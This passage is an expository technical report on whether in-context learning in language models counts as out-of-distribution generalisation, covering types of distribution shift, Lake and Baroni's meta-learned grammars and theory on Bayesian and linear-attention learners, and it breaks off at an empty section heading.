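# Does in-context generalisation count as out-of-distribution generalisation?

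## Background: learning from a prompt, and what a distribution shift is

In-context learning is a language model's use of information in its prompt to do a task, with no change to its weights. The term dates from 2020 and comes from research on large language models. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is good performance on cases that come from a different probability distribution than the training data. This idea is older and comes from statistics and from work on classifiers. Both involve a system coping with something new, but whether in-context learning is a case of OOD generalisation depends partly on what the model was trained on.

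### Pretraining and prompting

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its predictions depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. During pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous amount of text, and an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call this self-supervised learning and point out that it assumes no specific task in advance.

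Two routes lead from a pretrained model to a particular task. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of the task, usually thousands or more, and changes the weights. Prompting leaves the weights as they are: the user writes a piece of text, the prompt, and the model continues it. The prompt can hold an instruction, some worked examples, or both. This one holds only examples:

```
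3  → 8
10 → 15
21 → 26
40 →
```

A model that continues with 45 has done the task "add five", although the prompt contains no mention of addition. The task is the rule that links inputs to correct outputs. The query is the last line, which the model has to answer.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named this way of working in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, which was pretrained on 300 billion tokens according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). There were three conditions: zero-shot (an instruction and no examples), one-shot (a single example) and few-shot (as many examples as fit in GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100). In a test that involved removing random symbols from a word, accuracy rose with more examples, and it rose more steeply in the larger models. The weights stayed fixed throughout.

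Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, write the procedure down formally. Let x be the query, C the examples together with any instruction, and y₁, …, yₘ the candidate answers. The model M gives each candidate a score f, and the prediction is the candidate with the highest one:

ŷ = argmax over yⱼ of f_M(yⱼ, C, x)

Switching from "add five" to "translate into French" requires changing only C and the query. The survey also notes that the result depends heavily on the details of C, including the template, the choice of examples and even their order.

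Brown and colleagues left open whether any of this is learning. They explain in a footnote that their terms don't assume either that the model learns a new task from scratch as it processes the prompt or that it recognises a pattern it met in training. The second possibility is easy to imagine, because ordinary text sometimes repeats one small task, as a page of sums or a vocabulary list does, and a model that learns to predict such text well has practised on something close to a few-shot prompt. Their results also show that a raw few-shot score is a poor measure of how much the examples helped. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with the full set, so it reached about nine-tenths of its final score without any examples.

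### Distributions and ordinary generalisation

A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible case. In supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, each case is an input X, such as a film review, paired with an output Y, such as "positive". The distribution over these pairs is P(X,Y), and its support is the set of cases with non-zero probability. Data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if every case comes from the same distribution and no case affects which others appear.

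The standard machine learning experiment relies on that assumption. A researcher shuffles a set of labelled cases, trains a system on most of them and holds out the rest as a test set. Because both parts come from the same distribution, the average error on the test set is a fair estimate of the error to expect on new cases from that distribution. Low test error is generalisation in the ordinary sense, meaning that the system has done more than memorise the answers it saw in training.

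*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reports that scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later. Yet models with excellent held-out scores kept failing on slightly different data. In natural language inference, for example, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models did well from the hypothesis alone, because in the popular crowdsourced datasets a word of negation was a strong hint that the answer was "contradiction". The held-out cases had the same quirk as the training cases, so the test could not reveal that models were relying on it.

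OOD generalisation drops the assumption that training and test cases share a distribution. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, define the aim as a model f with the lowest expected loss on the test distribution, where the loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the right answer:

minimise E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] for (X,Y) from P_test, when P_train(X,Y) ≠ P_test(X,Y)

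In words, the system has low error on cases of a kind, or in proportions, that its training distribution did not have.

Any difference satisfies that inequality, from a slight change of topic to a total change of subject, and no system can cope with every possible difference. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same but every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. Nothing in the unlabelled pictures reveals the change, so no method can adapt to it. Yu and colleagues make the more general point that an OOD generalisation problem is solvable only under some assumption about the type and degree of the shift.

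### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X,Y) = P(X)·P(Y|X) = P(Y)·P(X|Y), and the classical kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. In the example from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a classifier trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. The cartoons look very different from the training photographs, but a cartoon cat is still labelled a cat.

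Label shift is a change in P(Y), the frequency of each class, while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. For example, one disease may become more common while every disease still produces the same symptoms as before. A system that predicts diagnoses from symptoms using the old frequencies will then predict that disease too rarely.

With concept shift P(Y|X) itself changes, so that the same input has a different right answer. Americans use different names for soft drinks in different parts of the country, and a translation system that is right in one region can be wrong in another. (The names of the shifts vary too. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in P(Y|X), which the textbook chapter calls concept shift.)

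The usual correction for covariate shift is to multiply the contribution of each training case by the ratio P_test(x)/P_train(x), so that cases typical of the test distribution count for more. This works only if every test input had some chance of appearing in training. For a test input outside the support of P_train, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. For example, if the test set includes cartoons but the training set has none, there are no training cartoons to reweight.

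Prompting complicates this scheme. The correct answer for the number 40 is 45 if the task is "add five" and 80 if the task is "double it". For a system that receives only the 40, a move from one task to the other is a concept shift. A language model also receives the worked pairs, and if X stands for the whole prompt, then the two tasks have different inputs and a single rule P(Y|X) can cover both. Hupkes and colleagues describe this effect more generally. The phrase "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara, but if the input also names the product, one rule can cover both uses. The concept shift then becomes a covariate shift, or no shift at all if the training data already had both kinds of input. So a change of task does not by itself put a prompt out of distribution. It also matters whether the training text contained prompts like it.

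### Why pretraining makes the definitions hard to apply

That kind of knowledge is easy to get for an ordinary classifier. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup with a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The company had samples from patients but found it hard to get blood from healthy men, so it asked university students to donate. Anyone who knew where the samples came from could predict that a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels and alcohol consumption, and that none of this would help with real patients. In less obvious cases, one can pool the training and test inputs, mark each with its origin, and train a second classifier to tell them apart. If the two sets are impossible to tell apart, P(X) has not shifted. This method needs no labels for the test cases, but it does need a sample of the training inputs.

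A pretrained language model has no training set for a task it learns from a prompt. In the formal scheme of Hupkes and colleagues, the set of task-specific training data is empty for in-context learning, which leaves only the comparison between the test data and all the pretraining data. The pretraining data covers a large part of the written web, so it can include text from both sides of a supposed shift. People outside the developer often cannot compare the test data with the pretraining corpus, because the corpus is not public.

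Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 generalisation experiments from 449 papers. They needed a separate category, "assumed shift", for work in which researchers claim to test generalisation without establishing how the test data relate to the training data. The share of such work had grown over the preceding years. They call this a movement in the wrong direction and suspect that the main cause is the use of large general-purpose corpora, which are often not public. One of their examples is BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Several of its tasks are meant to measure generalisation, but the models' training data are not public. Work can fall into this category even when the researchers have access to the training data. Hupkes and colleagues include the GPT-3 paper, although the GPT-3 team had the training data and searched it for copies of test items.

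Yu and colleagues consider how to define the distribution shift a fundamental open problem when a model already has so much information from pretraining. A model trained on photographs may do well on sketches because its pretraining data included sketches. In image recognition, they note, fitting only a simple linear layer on top of an unchanged pretrained network sometimes gave better OOD scores than fine-tuning the whole network, and better scores than some algorithms designed for OOD generalisation. On this reading, the good scores come from making better use of what pretraining supplied, and are weak evidence that the model can extrapolate from the training set.

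One response is to use test data too recent for the model to have seen. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, tried this with product reviews and medical diagnosis cases from datasets released in 2022, because ChatGPT's training text reportedly went up to 2021. They proposed the more modest label "out-of-example" for such data and conceded that the model might well have seen similar datasets. This matters because a newly written product review is hardly a new kind of text. New test data can also end up in later training sets. Yu and colleagues describe ObjectNet, a set of photographs newly taken so that no model could have trained on them, with varied rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds. Performance fell sharply, as intended, but later web crawls may include the same photographs.

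Another response is to build a small model whose training data are fully known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) still finds it hard to define truly OOD datasets for massively pretrained models, so it trains a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no spelling mistakes. The test then adds a single typo to each of a chosen percentage of the words. The model reads letter by letter, so typos do not change how the text is divided into tokens, and they are almost certainly out of distribution for this model. However, the result concerns a toy model trained on children's stories, and applying it to a commercial system requires further argument.

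Recent work still uses the older vocabulary. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, lists changes of language, domain and task distribution as shifts that can hurt a language model, and warns that performance can drop abruptly under severe shifts, such as a move to highly specialised jargon. But jargon is a severe shift only for a model that has seen little of it in training, and outsiders usually cannot check how much it has seen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goals, the form of the interaction or the hidden assumptions change.

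In the prompt about adding five, the query, 40, is larger than any input in the worked examples, so it is a new sort of case relative to those examples, but not relative to a training corpus full of arithmetic. When a language model picks up a rule from a few lines of text and applies it correctly to a fresh case, does that count as OOD generalisation? The answer determines what someone with an unfamiliar problem, such as a notation that a laboratory invented last month, can conclude from a good few-shot score. If the model scored well because it can work out rules that lie outside its training data, the laboratory has some reason to expect success with its notation. If it scored well because of long practice on tasks of the same form, the score measures how well it does familiar tasks, and the laboratory has learned very little about its own case.

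## Which distribution? The competing definitions

Whether the laboratory's notation counts as out of distribution depends on whether it is compared with the worked examples in the prompt, the text the model was trained on, or anything the developers had in mind when they built it. A prompt can be new in one comparison and routine in another, so two researchers can agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether it generalised out of distribution.

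### Points of comparison

The narrowest definition compares the query with the examples in the prompt. Suppose the examples are 2 → 7, 5 → 10 and 9 → 14, and the query is 400. If the inputs were random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, all three examples would have single-digit inputs in less than one in a million prompts, so the query almost certainly comes from a different distribution. In general, though, a handful of examples is not enough to identify the distribution they came from. Experimenters can usually state the shift exactly only because they wrote the program that generates the prompts.

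A wider comparison is with the training data, and its result depends on the unit compared. If the unit is the exact sequence of tokens, nearly every prompt is new. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, compare tasks instead. Each task is a linear function y = w·x, fixed by a list of weights w. During training, w comes from one region on the surface of a sphere, and the test can use a w from anywhere on that surface. A w from outside the training region is out of distribution, while a w from inside it that was never used in training is unseen but still in distribution, just as a held-out photograph is.

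Developers can put knowledge into a system without training it, so Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation is success in situations the system has not met, and developer-aware generalisation is success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. One of his examples is ANALOGY, a program that Evans wrote in the 1960s to solve geometric puzzles from intelligence tests. The program had no training set, so every puzzle was new to it. But Evans had worked out the abstract form of the puzzles and coded the solution, so in Chollet's view the developer solved the test.

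The same thing can happen with a language model if the company developing it knows that a test will consist of letter puzzles. The company can write thousands of practice puzzles for training, or it can build a letter-puzzle tool and attach it to the model. The tool isn't in the training data, so only the developer-aware definition would take it into account. Chollet wants test tasks to be unknown to both the system and its developers, and he proposed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) benchmark with that aim.

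### Prompt-level and task-level shift

For most experiments on in-context learning, the first two comparisons matter most, and they vary independently. Suppose the training text contained a lot of addition but never this rule: reverse the digits of a number, then subtract its original last digit. The rule turns 52 into 25 − 2 = 23.

| | Familiar task (add five) | New task (reverse and subtract) |
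|---|---|---|
| **Query resembles the examples** | 2 → 7, 5 → 10, 9 → 14, 6 → ? | 52 → 23, 71 → 16, 84 → 44, 63 → ? |
| **Query differs from the examples** | 2 → 7, 5 → 10, 9 → 14, 400 → ? | 52 → 23, 71 → 16, 84 → 44, 4017 → ? |

The top left cell is standard few-shot prompting, with no shift of either kind. The bottom left has only a prompt-level shift. The task is still ordinary addition, so a model that recognises it can answer 405 using what it learned in training. A correct answer rules out simple retrieval, since copying the nearest example's label would give 14, but it is weak evidence that the model can learn a rule it never trained on.

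In the top right cell the query is one more two-digit number, so it is unremarkable next to the examples. What is new is the rule, and an answer of 33 is some evidence that the model worked it out from the prompt. (Only some, because reversing digits and subtracting are both familiar operations, and a sceptic could say that only the combination is new.)

In the bottom right cell, which has both shifts, the intended answer for 4017 is 7104 − 7 = 7097. But the three examples fit the rule "nine times the second digit plus the first" equally well, and that rule also gives 33 for 63 but gives 4 for 4017. Under prompt-level shift, the examples may therefore not settle the answer to the query, even if they settle it for queries like themselves.

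### The case for "no": a prompt is one more learning episode

The main argument against counting in-context learning as OOD generalisation starts from what training already involves. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes in-context learning as a product of meta-learning, or learning to learn. In meta-learning, a system trains on many short episodes, each with its own rule that the system can infer only from the earlier part of the episode. Over many episodes, the weights come to encode a general way of using earlier information to predict what follows.

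They define a non-trivial sequence task as one in which context is needed to do as well as possible. Let o₁, …, o_t be the observations so far, D the distribution of sequences, L the loss, and π* the best possible predictor given what it can see. The condition is:

E_D[L(π*(o₁, …, o_t))] < E_D[L(π*(o_t, t))]

The predictor on the left uses everything up to now, while the one on the right uses only the current observation and its position in the sequence. (The paper prints the two sides the other way round, which for a loss would mean that context makes predictions worse, but its wording makes the intended direction clear.) Including the position excludes tasks such as reciting one fixed list, where the only information needed from the context is how far along the list one is.

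Lampinen and colleagues propose that any distribution of this kind will elicit some form of in-context learning. Ordinary prose qualifies. In "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", the plural verb "feed" depends on "Boys", four words earlier. "Alex has a pet snake. Blake has a pet hamster." repeats one structure with different contents, much as a few-shot prompt does. Their smallest example is a memory task, in which a network receives a list of numbers at the first step and must output it after a delay. The trained network can reproduce lists that never occurred in training, although storing and repeating lists is the task it was trained on.

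This view could easily lead to the conclusion that in-context generalisation is not out-of-distribution, although Lampinen and colleagues do not draw it. Training on text amounts to training on a huge number of episodes, each with its own hidden rule, and a few-shot prompt is another episode. If the prompt comes from the same distribution of episodes, success on it is ordinary generalisation, with each episode playing the role of a single photograph in image classification. A new rule does not by itself put an episode out of distribution, just as new pixels do not put a held-out photograph out of distribution. The argument also covers prompt-level shift. If sums in the training text often went from small numbers to large ones, a prompt that goes from 2, 5 and 9 to 400 is a familiar kind of episode too.

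### The case for "yes": the rule may lie outside the training tasks

The argument for "no" has a condition in it, namely that the new episode comes from the same distribution as the old ones. The probability of an episode factors into the probability of its task and the probability of the examples and query given that task:

P(episode) = P(task) · P(examples, query | task)

If the training distribution gives a task zero probability, it also gives zero probability to every episode built on that task. Training on few-shot prompts makes the layout of arrows and line breaks familiar, but it doesn't bring an arbitrary rule into the distribution's support. A correct answer on such a task is therefore OOD generalisation at the level of tasks.

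Practice on episodes also doesn't guarantee success on new ones. Lampinen and colleagues point out that an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the last few, adapts to context in a basic way but shows no interesting generalisation. A few-shot prompted language model may do well on some held-out tasks and fail on others that are far from its training data or conflict with it. We would have no reason to expect this pattern if every prompt were just another draw from a familiar distribution.

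The dispute therefore depends on how wide the training distribution is, which is hard to define for web text. If its support is just the set of sequences in the corpus, almost every prompt falls outside it, and OOD generalisation becomes trivial. If the corpus is treated as a sample from everything people might have written, the support is so wide that even the laboratory's notation may fall inside it, and OOD generalisation becomes close to impossible. Goddard and colleagues consider training on data so large and diverse that nothing is out of distribution, and reply that there will always be novel tasks. That seems right, but it doesn't identify which tasks are novel. Nobody has written down the distribution of tasks in a web corpus, so for a commercial model it is conjecture to say either that a task is one more familiar episode or that its rule is outside the training distribution.

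### Degrees instead of a yes or no

Lampinen and colleagues would rather ask how far in-context learning generalises, and along which dimension. They propose three.

One dimension is what the model learns, which may be a new task or one it recovers from training. As evidence that recovery is possible, they cite a finding that models sometimes do a task accurately even when the answers in the examples are random. Another dimension is how the prompt presents the task. The same rule can come as worked examples, a written instruction, an explanation or a picture, and a model that picks up the laboratory's notation from ten examples might fail with a written definition of it. The third is how the model applies what it has learned. A model that has inferred a function from whole numbers might be asked to apply it to fractions, to extend it by analogy to letters or underground stations, or to write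 code that computes it. They give an edited conversation in which a language model did several things of this sort, which shows that it can happen but not how often.

The columns of the table above correspond roughly to what is learned and the rows to how it is applied. The table has no axis for presentation. Lampinen and colleagues concede that the dimensions are not fully separable. If a model sees "add five" with numbers and then turns the letter "a" into "f", one can call this either a flexible application of a known function or the learning of a new task, a letter cipher.

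A graded description is more informative than a yes or a no, but it has no unit of distance, and anyone who wants to claim OOD generalisation still has to draw a line somewhere. Chollet names several places to draw it. A program that plays noughts and crosses by searching every position does not generalise at all, because it faces no uncertainty. Local generalisation means handling new points from a known distribution, given a dense sample of it. Broad generalisation means handling a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. Extreme generalisation means handling new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. In 2019 he thought that only humans, and possibly some other animals, had reached this last level.

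Some researchers test game-playing systems on new levels generated by a program. Chollet counts success on these levels as local generalisation, because they are new samples from a known distribution. His reasoning is a useful precedent for the most discussed experiment on learning new rules from examples, which has a very similar design but uses grammars instead of game levels.

### Lake and Baroni's grammars

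In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) responded to a 1988 criticism of neural networks by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", and that neural networks do not explain why such abilities come together. Lake and Baroni set out to show that a standard network can acquire this kind of systematic behaviour through practice.

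Their task uses invented words that translate into rows of coloured circles. Some words name a colour: "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. Others are functions. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red red red. "Blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red. The learner sees 14 study examples and then answers 10 queries, some of which combine functions in longer phrases than any study example. One colour word appears only on its own in the study examples, but the queries use it with the functions.

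The network is a small transformer with about 1.4 million weights. It trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar of four colour words and three functions. It receives the study examples and the query as one input, and its weights are frozen at test time, so it must learn each test grammar in context. Lake and Baroni excluded from training the grammar used in the human experiment and any grammar that would match it if the words and colours were renamed.

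The network from the best of ten training runs got every query right when it gave its most probable answer. When answers were sampled from its output probabilities instead, 82.4% were correct, against 80.7% for the 25 human participants. The similarity is partly by design, since a fifth of the training answers imitated typical human errors. On outputs longer than any in the study examples, the network scored 77.8% and people 72.5%. The same architecture trained only on the 14 study examples, without the episodes, got nothing right in ten runs. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* extends the result to another task, in which a network gave correct answers after meta-learning for combinations of colour and animal that its study examples did not include.

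This is clearly OOD generalisation by the prompt-level comparison, but mostly not by comparison with training. Lake and Baroni make the same distinction. They conclude that the method works when the new episode is in distribution with respect to the training episodes, even if the queries are out of distribution with respect to the study examples, but that it will not make a standard network generalise to episodes outside the training distribution. Their supplementary material reports some success with rules that played no part in training. But on SCAN and COGS, two benchmarks that involve translating sentences into actions or logical formulas, variants of the network had under 1% error with new words and word combinations, and 100% error on longer outputs and on new, more complex sentence structures.

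In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) question how new the test grammars were. Lake and Baroni had counted a validation grammar as new if it matched no training grammar under any reordering of the rules. Woydt and colleagues ignored the choice of words and colours and compared only the combinations of functions. They found that 179 of the 200 validation grammars had a combination that already occurred in training. The two counts are compatible, because only Lake and Baroni's treats "fep means three times" and "dax means three times" as different tasks. Woydt and colleagues say that high scores on such grammars could come from memorising patterns of operations and reading off the current labels from the study examples. They call for tests on several types of out-of-distribution episode.

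Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, ran tests of this kind. Training had included only functions with outputs of two to eight circles. They replaced "three times" in the held-out grammar with "n times" and varied n. The network could learn the function when n was between two and eight, though accuracy fell as the outputs got longer and rarer in training. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or just once. For lengths outside the range, it failed even when the study examples included the answer to the query and it only had to copy it. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new models without functions of length four. These models could not reliably learn "four times", although their training included shorter and longer repetitions.

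Some failures occurred well inside the training range. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 new queries for the held-out grammar and ran each under every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment and 25 incorrectly under every assignment. For one failing query, Lake suggested shuffling the study examples in case their fixed order was to blame. Shuffling raised the share of intended answers from 46% to 64%, but much of the failure remained unexplained.

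Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, defend the general approach on other grounds. They argue that conventional training gives a network neither an incentive to generalise systematically nor a chance to practise it, so its failures are weak evidence of what networks can do. Meta-learning provides both by directly maximising the probability of the correct answer given the demonstrations and the query. They think that training on internet text partly does the same for large language models. On this view, the method is meant to make training episodes match test episodes. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it supports answering "no" to this report's question, because it attributes the success to practice on episodes of the same kind.

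The held-out grammar is also a problem for a definition based on support alone. Lake and Baroni deliberately removed it from the generator, so it had zero probability under the training distribution and was strictly out of distribution. Goodale and Mascarenhas removed "four times" in the same way. The definition treats the two cases alike, but the network handled the held-out grammar and did not reliably handle "four times". This is probably because the grammar was missing only as a combination, and every word and function in it had occurred in training, as Goodale and Mascarenhas note, while "four times" was missing as an operation. A claim that a task was "not in the training distribution" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the combination, the parts or only the names were left out.

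### Two limits on any definition

One alternative to these definitions is a geometrical test. Each input is a point in space, and the convex hull of the training data is the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. A new point inside the hull counts as interpolation, and one outside counts as extrapolation. This works tolerably for single numbers. If the training examples are 2 and 9, then 6 is inside the hull and 400 is outside.

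With many dimensions the test breaks down. Suppose there are N training points with d independent coordinates, and a new point comes from the very same distribution. To be inside the hull it must at least avoid being the largest or the smallest value on every coordinate. On one coordinate the chance of that is (N − 1)/(N + 1), since each of the N + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, and equally likely to be the smallest. Hence:

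P(inside the hull) ≤ ((N − 1)/(N + 1))^d

For N = 1,000 and d = 1 this gives 99.8%. For d = 10,000 it gives about two in a billion, although the distribution has not changed. In 2021 Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued more generally in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that the number of training points has to grow exponentially with the dimension to keep new points inside the hull. A prompt of a few hundred tokens, each represented by hundreds of numbers or more, has far more than 10,000 dimensions. Almost any prompt therefore lies outside the hull of the training data, so being outside it is not evidence of OOD generalisation. Nor does being inside the hull show that a prompt is in-distribution. Four lies between three and five, well inside the hull of the trained repetition counts, but the models that had not been trained on "four times" still failed on it.

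The other limit, which the swapped cat and dog labels illustrate, is that transfer is possible only if something stays the same between training and test. Suppose a prompt leaves k inputs without answers, one of them the query, and each input has m possible outputs. Then m^k rules agree with the examples, and m^(k−1) of them give any particular answer to the query. If all these rules are equally likely, every method of answering succeeds with probability 1/m, which is chance. Answering 405 to the query 400 is better than guessing only because some rules, such as always adding five, are more plausible than others, and the model has to get its preference for those rules from its training or design.

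Researchers who study OOD generalisation therefore always hold something fixed. Goddard and colleagues change the weights but keep every task linear. Lake and Baroni keep the vocabulary, the layout of the episodes and the range of possible functions the same. Even for extreme generalisation, Chollet requires new tasks to share abstract features with earlier ones.

This weakens one version of the argument for "no". Every case of successful transfer has something in common with training, so if any overlap between a prompt and the training episodes ruled out OOD generalisation, it could never occur. The objection has to be that the shared part was enough to produce the answer. In the laboratory's case, that depends on the notation. If the notation only puts new symbols on ordinary arithmetic, most of the task is shared and the model has to learn a relabelling. If its operations are also new,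 the model has to get them from the prompt to answer correctly.

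## Theory: when learning from context can reach beyond the training tasks

It is hard to say how much an invented notation or grammar shares with a model's training data. Theorists mostly avoid this difficulty by studying linear functions, where each task is a short list of numbers and they can compute its distance from the training tasks. For some simple learners, they can then prove which new tasks the learner can and cannot pick up from a prompt.

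### Linear regression in a prompt

In the set-up that Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, a prompt is a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) followed by a query x. Each input is a list of d numbers, and each output follows the rule

y = w·x + noise

where w is a list of d weights and w·x means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With w = (2, −1), the input (3, 1) has the output 5, give or take the noise. The list w is the task. It stays the same within a prompt and changes from one prompt to the next, so the network has to estimate it from the pairs and apply the estimate to the query.

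*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) distinguishes three shifts in this model. Task shift is a task-level shift in which w has a different distribution in the test prompts than in the training prompts. Query shift is a prompt-level shift in which the query comes from a different distribution than the other inputs in its prompt. In covariate shift, the inputs of the whole prompt differ from those in training, for example by all being twice as large, but the query still resembles the examples and the rule may be familiar.

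### Why an ideal Bayesian cannot leave its support

One influential account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference about which training task produced the prompt. Xie and colleagues proposed it in 2021, and Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set out the model. Every training document has a hidden concept θ, and the document's tokens come from a process that depends on θ. The training text is therefore a mixture over concepts:

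p(text) = ∫ p(text | θ) p₀(θ) dθ

A few-shot prompt consists of independent example pairs that share one concept θ*, with a separator after each pair. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a model that has learned the training distribution p gives the right answer once the prompt has enough examples. The theorem allows some departure from p, because such a prompt is unlike typical training text. But θ* is one of the concepts that generated that text, so the model only has to recognise it.

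The linear model shows what happens when the task is not one of those. Before reading the prompt, an ideal Bayesian learner has a prior p(w), which is the distribution of tasks in training. After reading the pairs it has a posterior:

p(w | pairs) ∝ p(w) · p(y₁ | x₁, w) · … · p(yₙ | xₙ, w)

If p(w) = 0, the product is zero however many examples there are. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is ŵ·x, where ŵ is the average of the permitted tasks, weighted by the posterior.

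With more examples, the weights settle on one place. Suppose the true task w* is excluded, the inputs are standard normal and the noise is normal with variance σ². A permitted task w then has an average squared error of σ² + |w − w*|² on the pairs in the prompt. For two permitted tasks w and v, the log of the odds of w against v changes over n examples by about

−n(|w − w*|² − |v − w*|²) / 2σ²

This grows in proportion to n, so almost all the posterior weight ends up on the permitted task nearest to w*.

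An example in the plane shows how bad the result can be. In training, w is always an arrow of length one that points within 30° of due east, with every direction in that range equally likely. The test task also has length one, but it points due north. The nearest permitted task is at the edge of the range, 60° away from w*. With standard normal inputs, the squared error in excess of the noise is |ŵ − w*|², which for two arrows of length one at 60° is

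2 − 2 cos 60° = 1

A learner that ignores the prompt and always answers zero has an excess error of |w*|², which is also 1, so the ideal Bayesian does no better even after unlimited examples. Before the first example it does worse, because it predicts with the average permitted task, which points due east with a length of 0.95 and has an excess error of 1.91. Its excess error never falls below 1, because no weighted average of permitted tasks is closer to w* than the task at the edge. The ideal Bayesian also becomes confident fairly quickly. With a noise variance of 0.25, ten examples typically reduce the odds of the task at 20° against the task at 30° to about 1 in 550.

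Least squares uses no prior. It chooses the w that minimises the total squared error on the pairs. With standard normal inputs, its expected excess error is σ²d/(n − d − 1), whatever the direction of w*. With the same noise and 50 examples, this error is about 0.01, and it tends to zero as examples are added.

The prior is a real advantage as long as the task does come from the training range, since the learner then needs fewer examples. Goddard and colleagues saw this in transformers trained on a narrow region of the sphere of tasks. On short prompts with tasks from that region, these networks had lower errors than least squares. Networks trained on a wide enough region, reaching about 120° from its centre, also handled tasks outside it, where the ideal Bayesian fails. Goddard and colleagues attribute this directly to the networks' failure to fit the Bayesian solution. (They place the ideal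 estimate on the trained region itself. An average of points on a sphere really lies inside the sphere, but it still cannot reach an excluded task on the surface.)

This result counts against the hope that better training alone will produce OOD generalisation. Even a network that matched the ideal predictor on every possible prompt would fail on the excluded tasks.

### What a linear attention layer takes from training

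A trained network's computation depends on its architecture. In an attention layer, a transformer compares the query with each earlier item and adds up the contents of those items, weighted by the comparison scores. Standard attention first passes the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention omits the softmax, which makes the algebra simple enough to solve.

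Zhang and colleagues analysed a single layer of this kind. They assumed an unlimited supply of training prompts, noiseless outputs, normally distributed inputs, tasks w from a standard normal distribution, and a suitable choice of starting weights. They proved that training (in the limit of very small steps) reaches the lowest loss possible for this architecture, and that the trained network then predicts

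ŷ = xᵀ Γ⁻¹ · (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ

where M is the number of examples in the test prompt. The matrix Γ belongs to the network's weights. If the training prompts were long, it is close to Λ, the covariance matrix of the training inputs, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The sum comes from the prompt. Since y = w·x, its average approaches the covariance of the test inputs multiplied by w. When the test inputs are distributed like the training inputs, the two covariances cancel and w·x remains.

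All three results on shifts follow from this formula. The network tolerates task shift because the derivation doesn't depend on how w was chosen. It also tolerates query shift if the prompt is long, because the query x enters only at the end. On a short prompt, the network predicts zero for any query at right angles to every example input. The network fails under covariate shift because the stored covariance no longer matches the one in the prompt. If all inputs are c times as large as in training, the prediction is about c² times the right answer, so doubling the inputs makes it about four times the right answer. Least squares would still give the right answer.

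The success under task shift is less impressive than it sounds, because a standard normal distribution gives non-zero density to every w, so no linear task lies outside the support. Non-linear tasks do lie outside it, but for them the theorem guarantees only an error close to that of the best linear predictor. Suppose d = 1, the inputs are standard normal and the test task is y = x². The contributions from positive and negative inputs cancel in the sum, so the network outputs roughly zero for every query, including x = 3, where the right answer is 9.

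Varying the inputs during training does not make this architecture robust to covariate shift. When Zhang and colleagues drew a new input covariance for each training prompt, the average prediction in one case was a third of the correct answer. A larger network with the GPT-2 architecture did better when trained on such varied inputs, but it still performed worse than least squares when the test inputs had nine times the training variance. The failure therefore comes partly from the single linear layer and not only from the training data.

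### Tasks with zero training density

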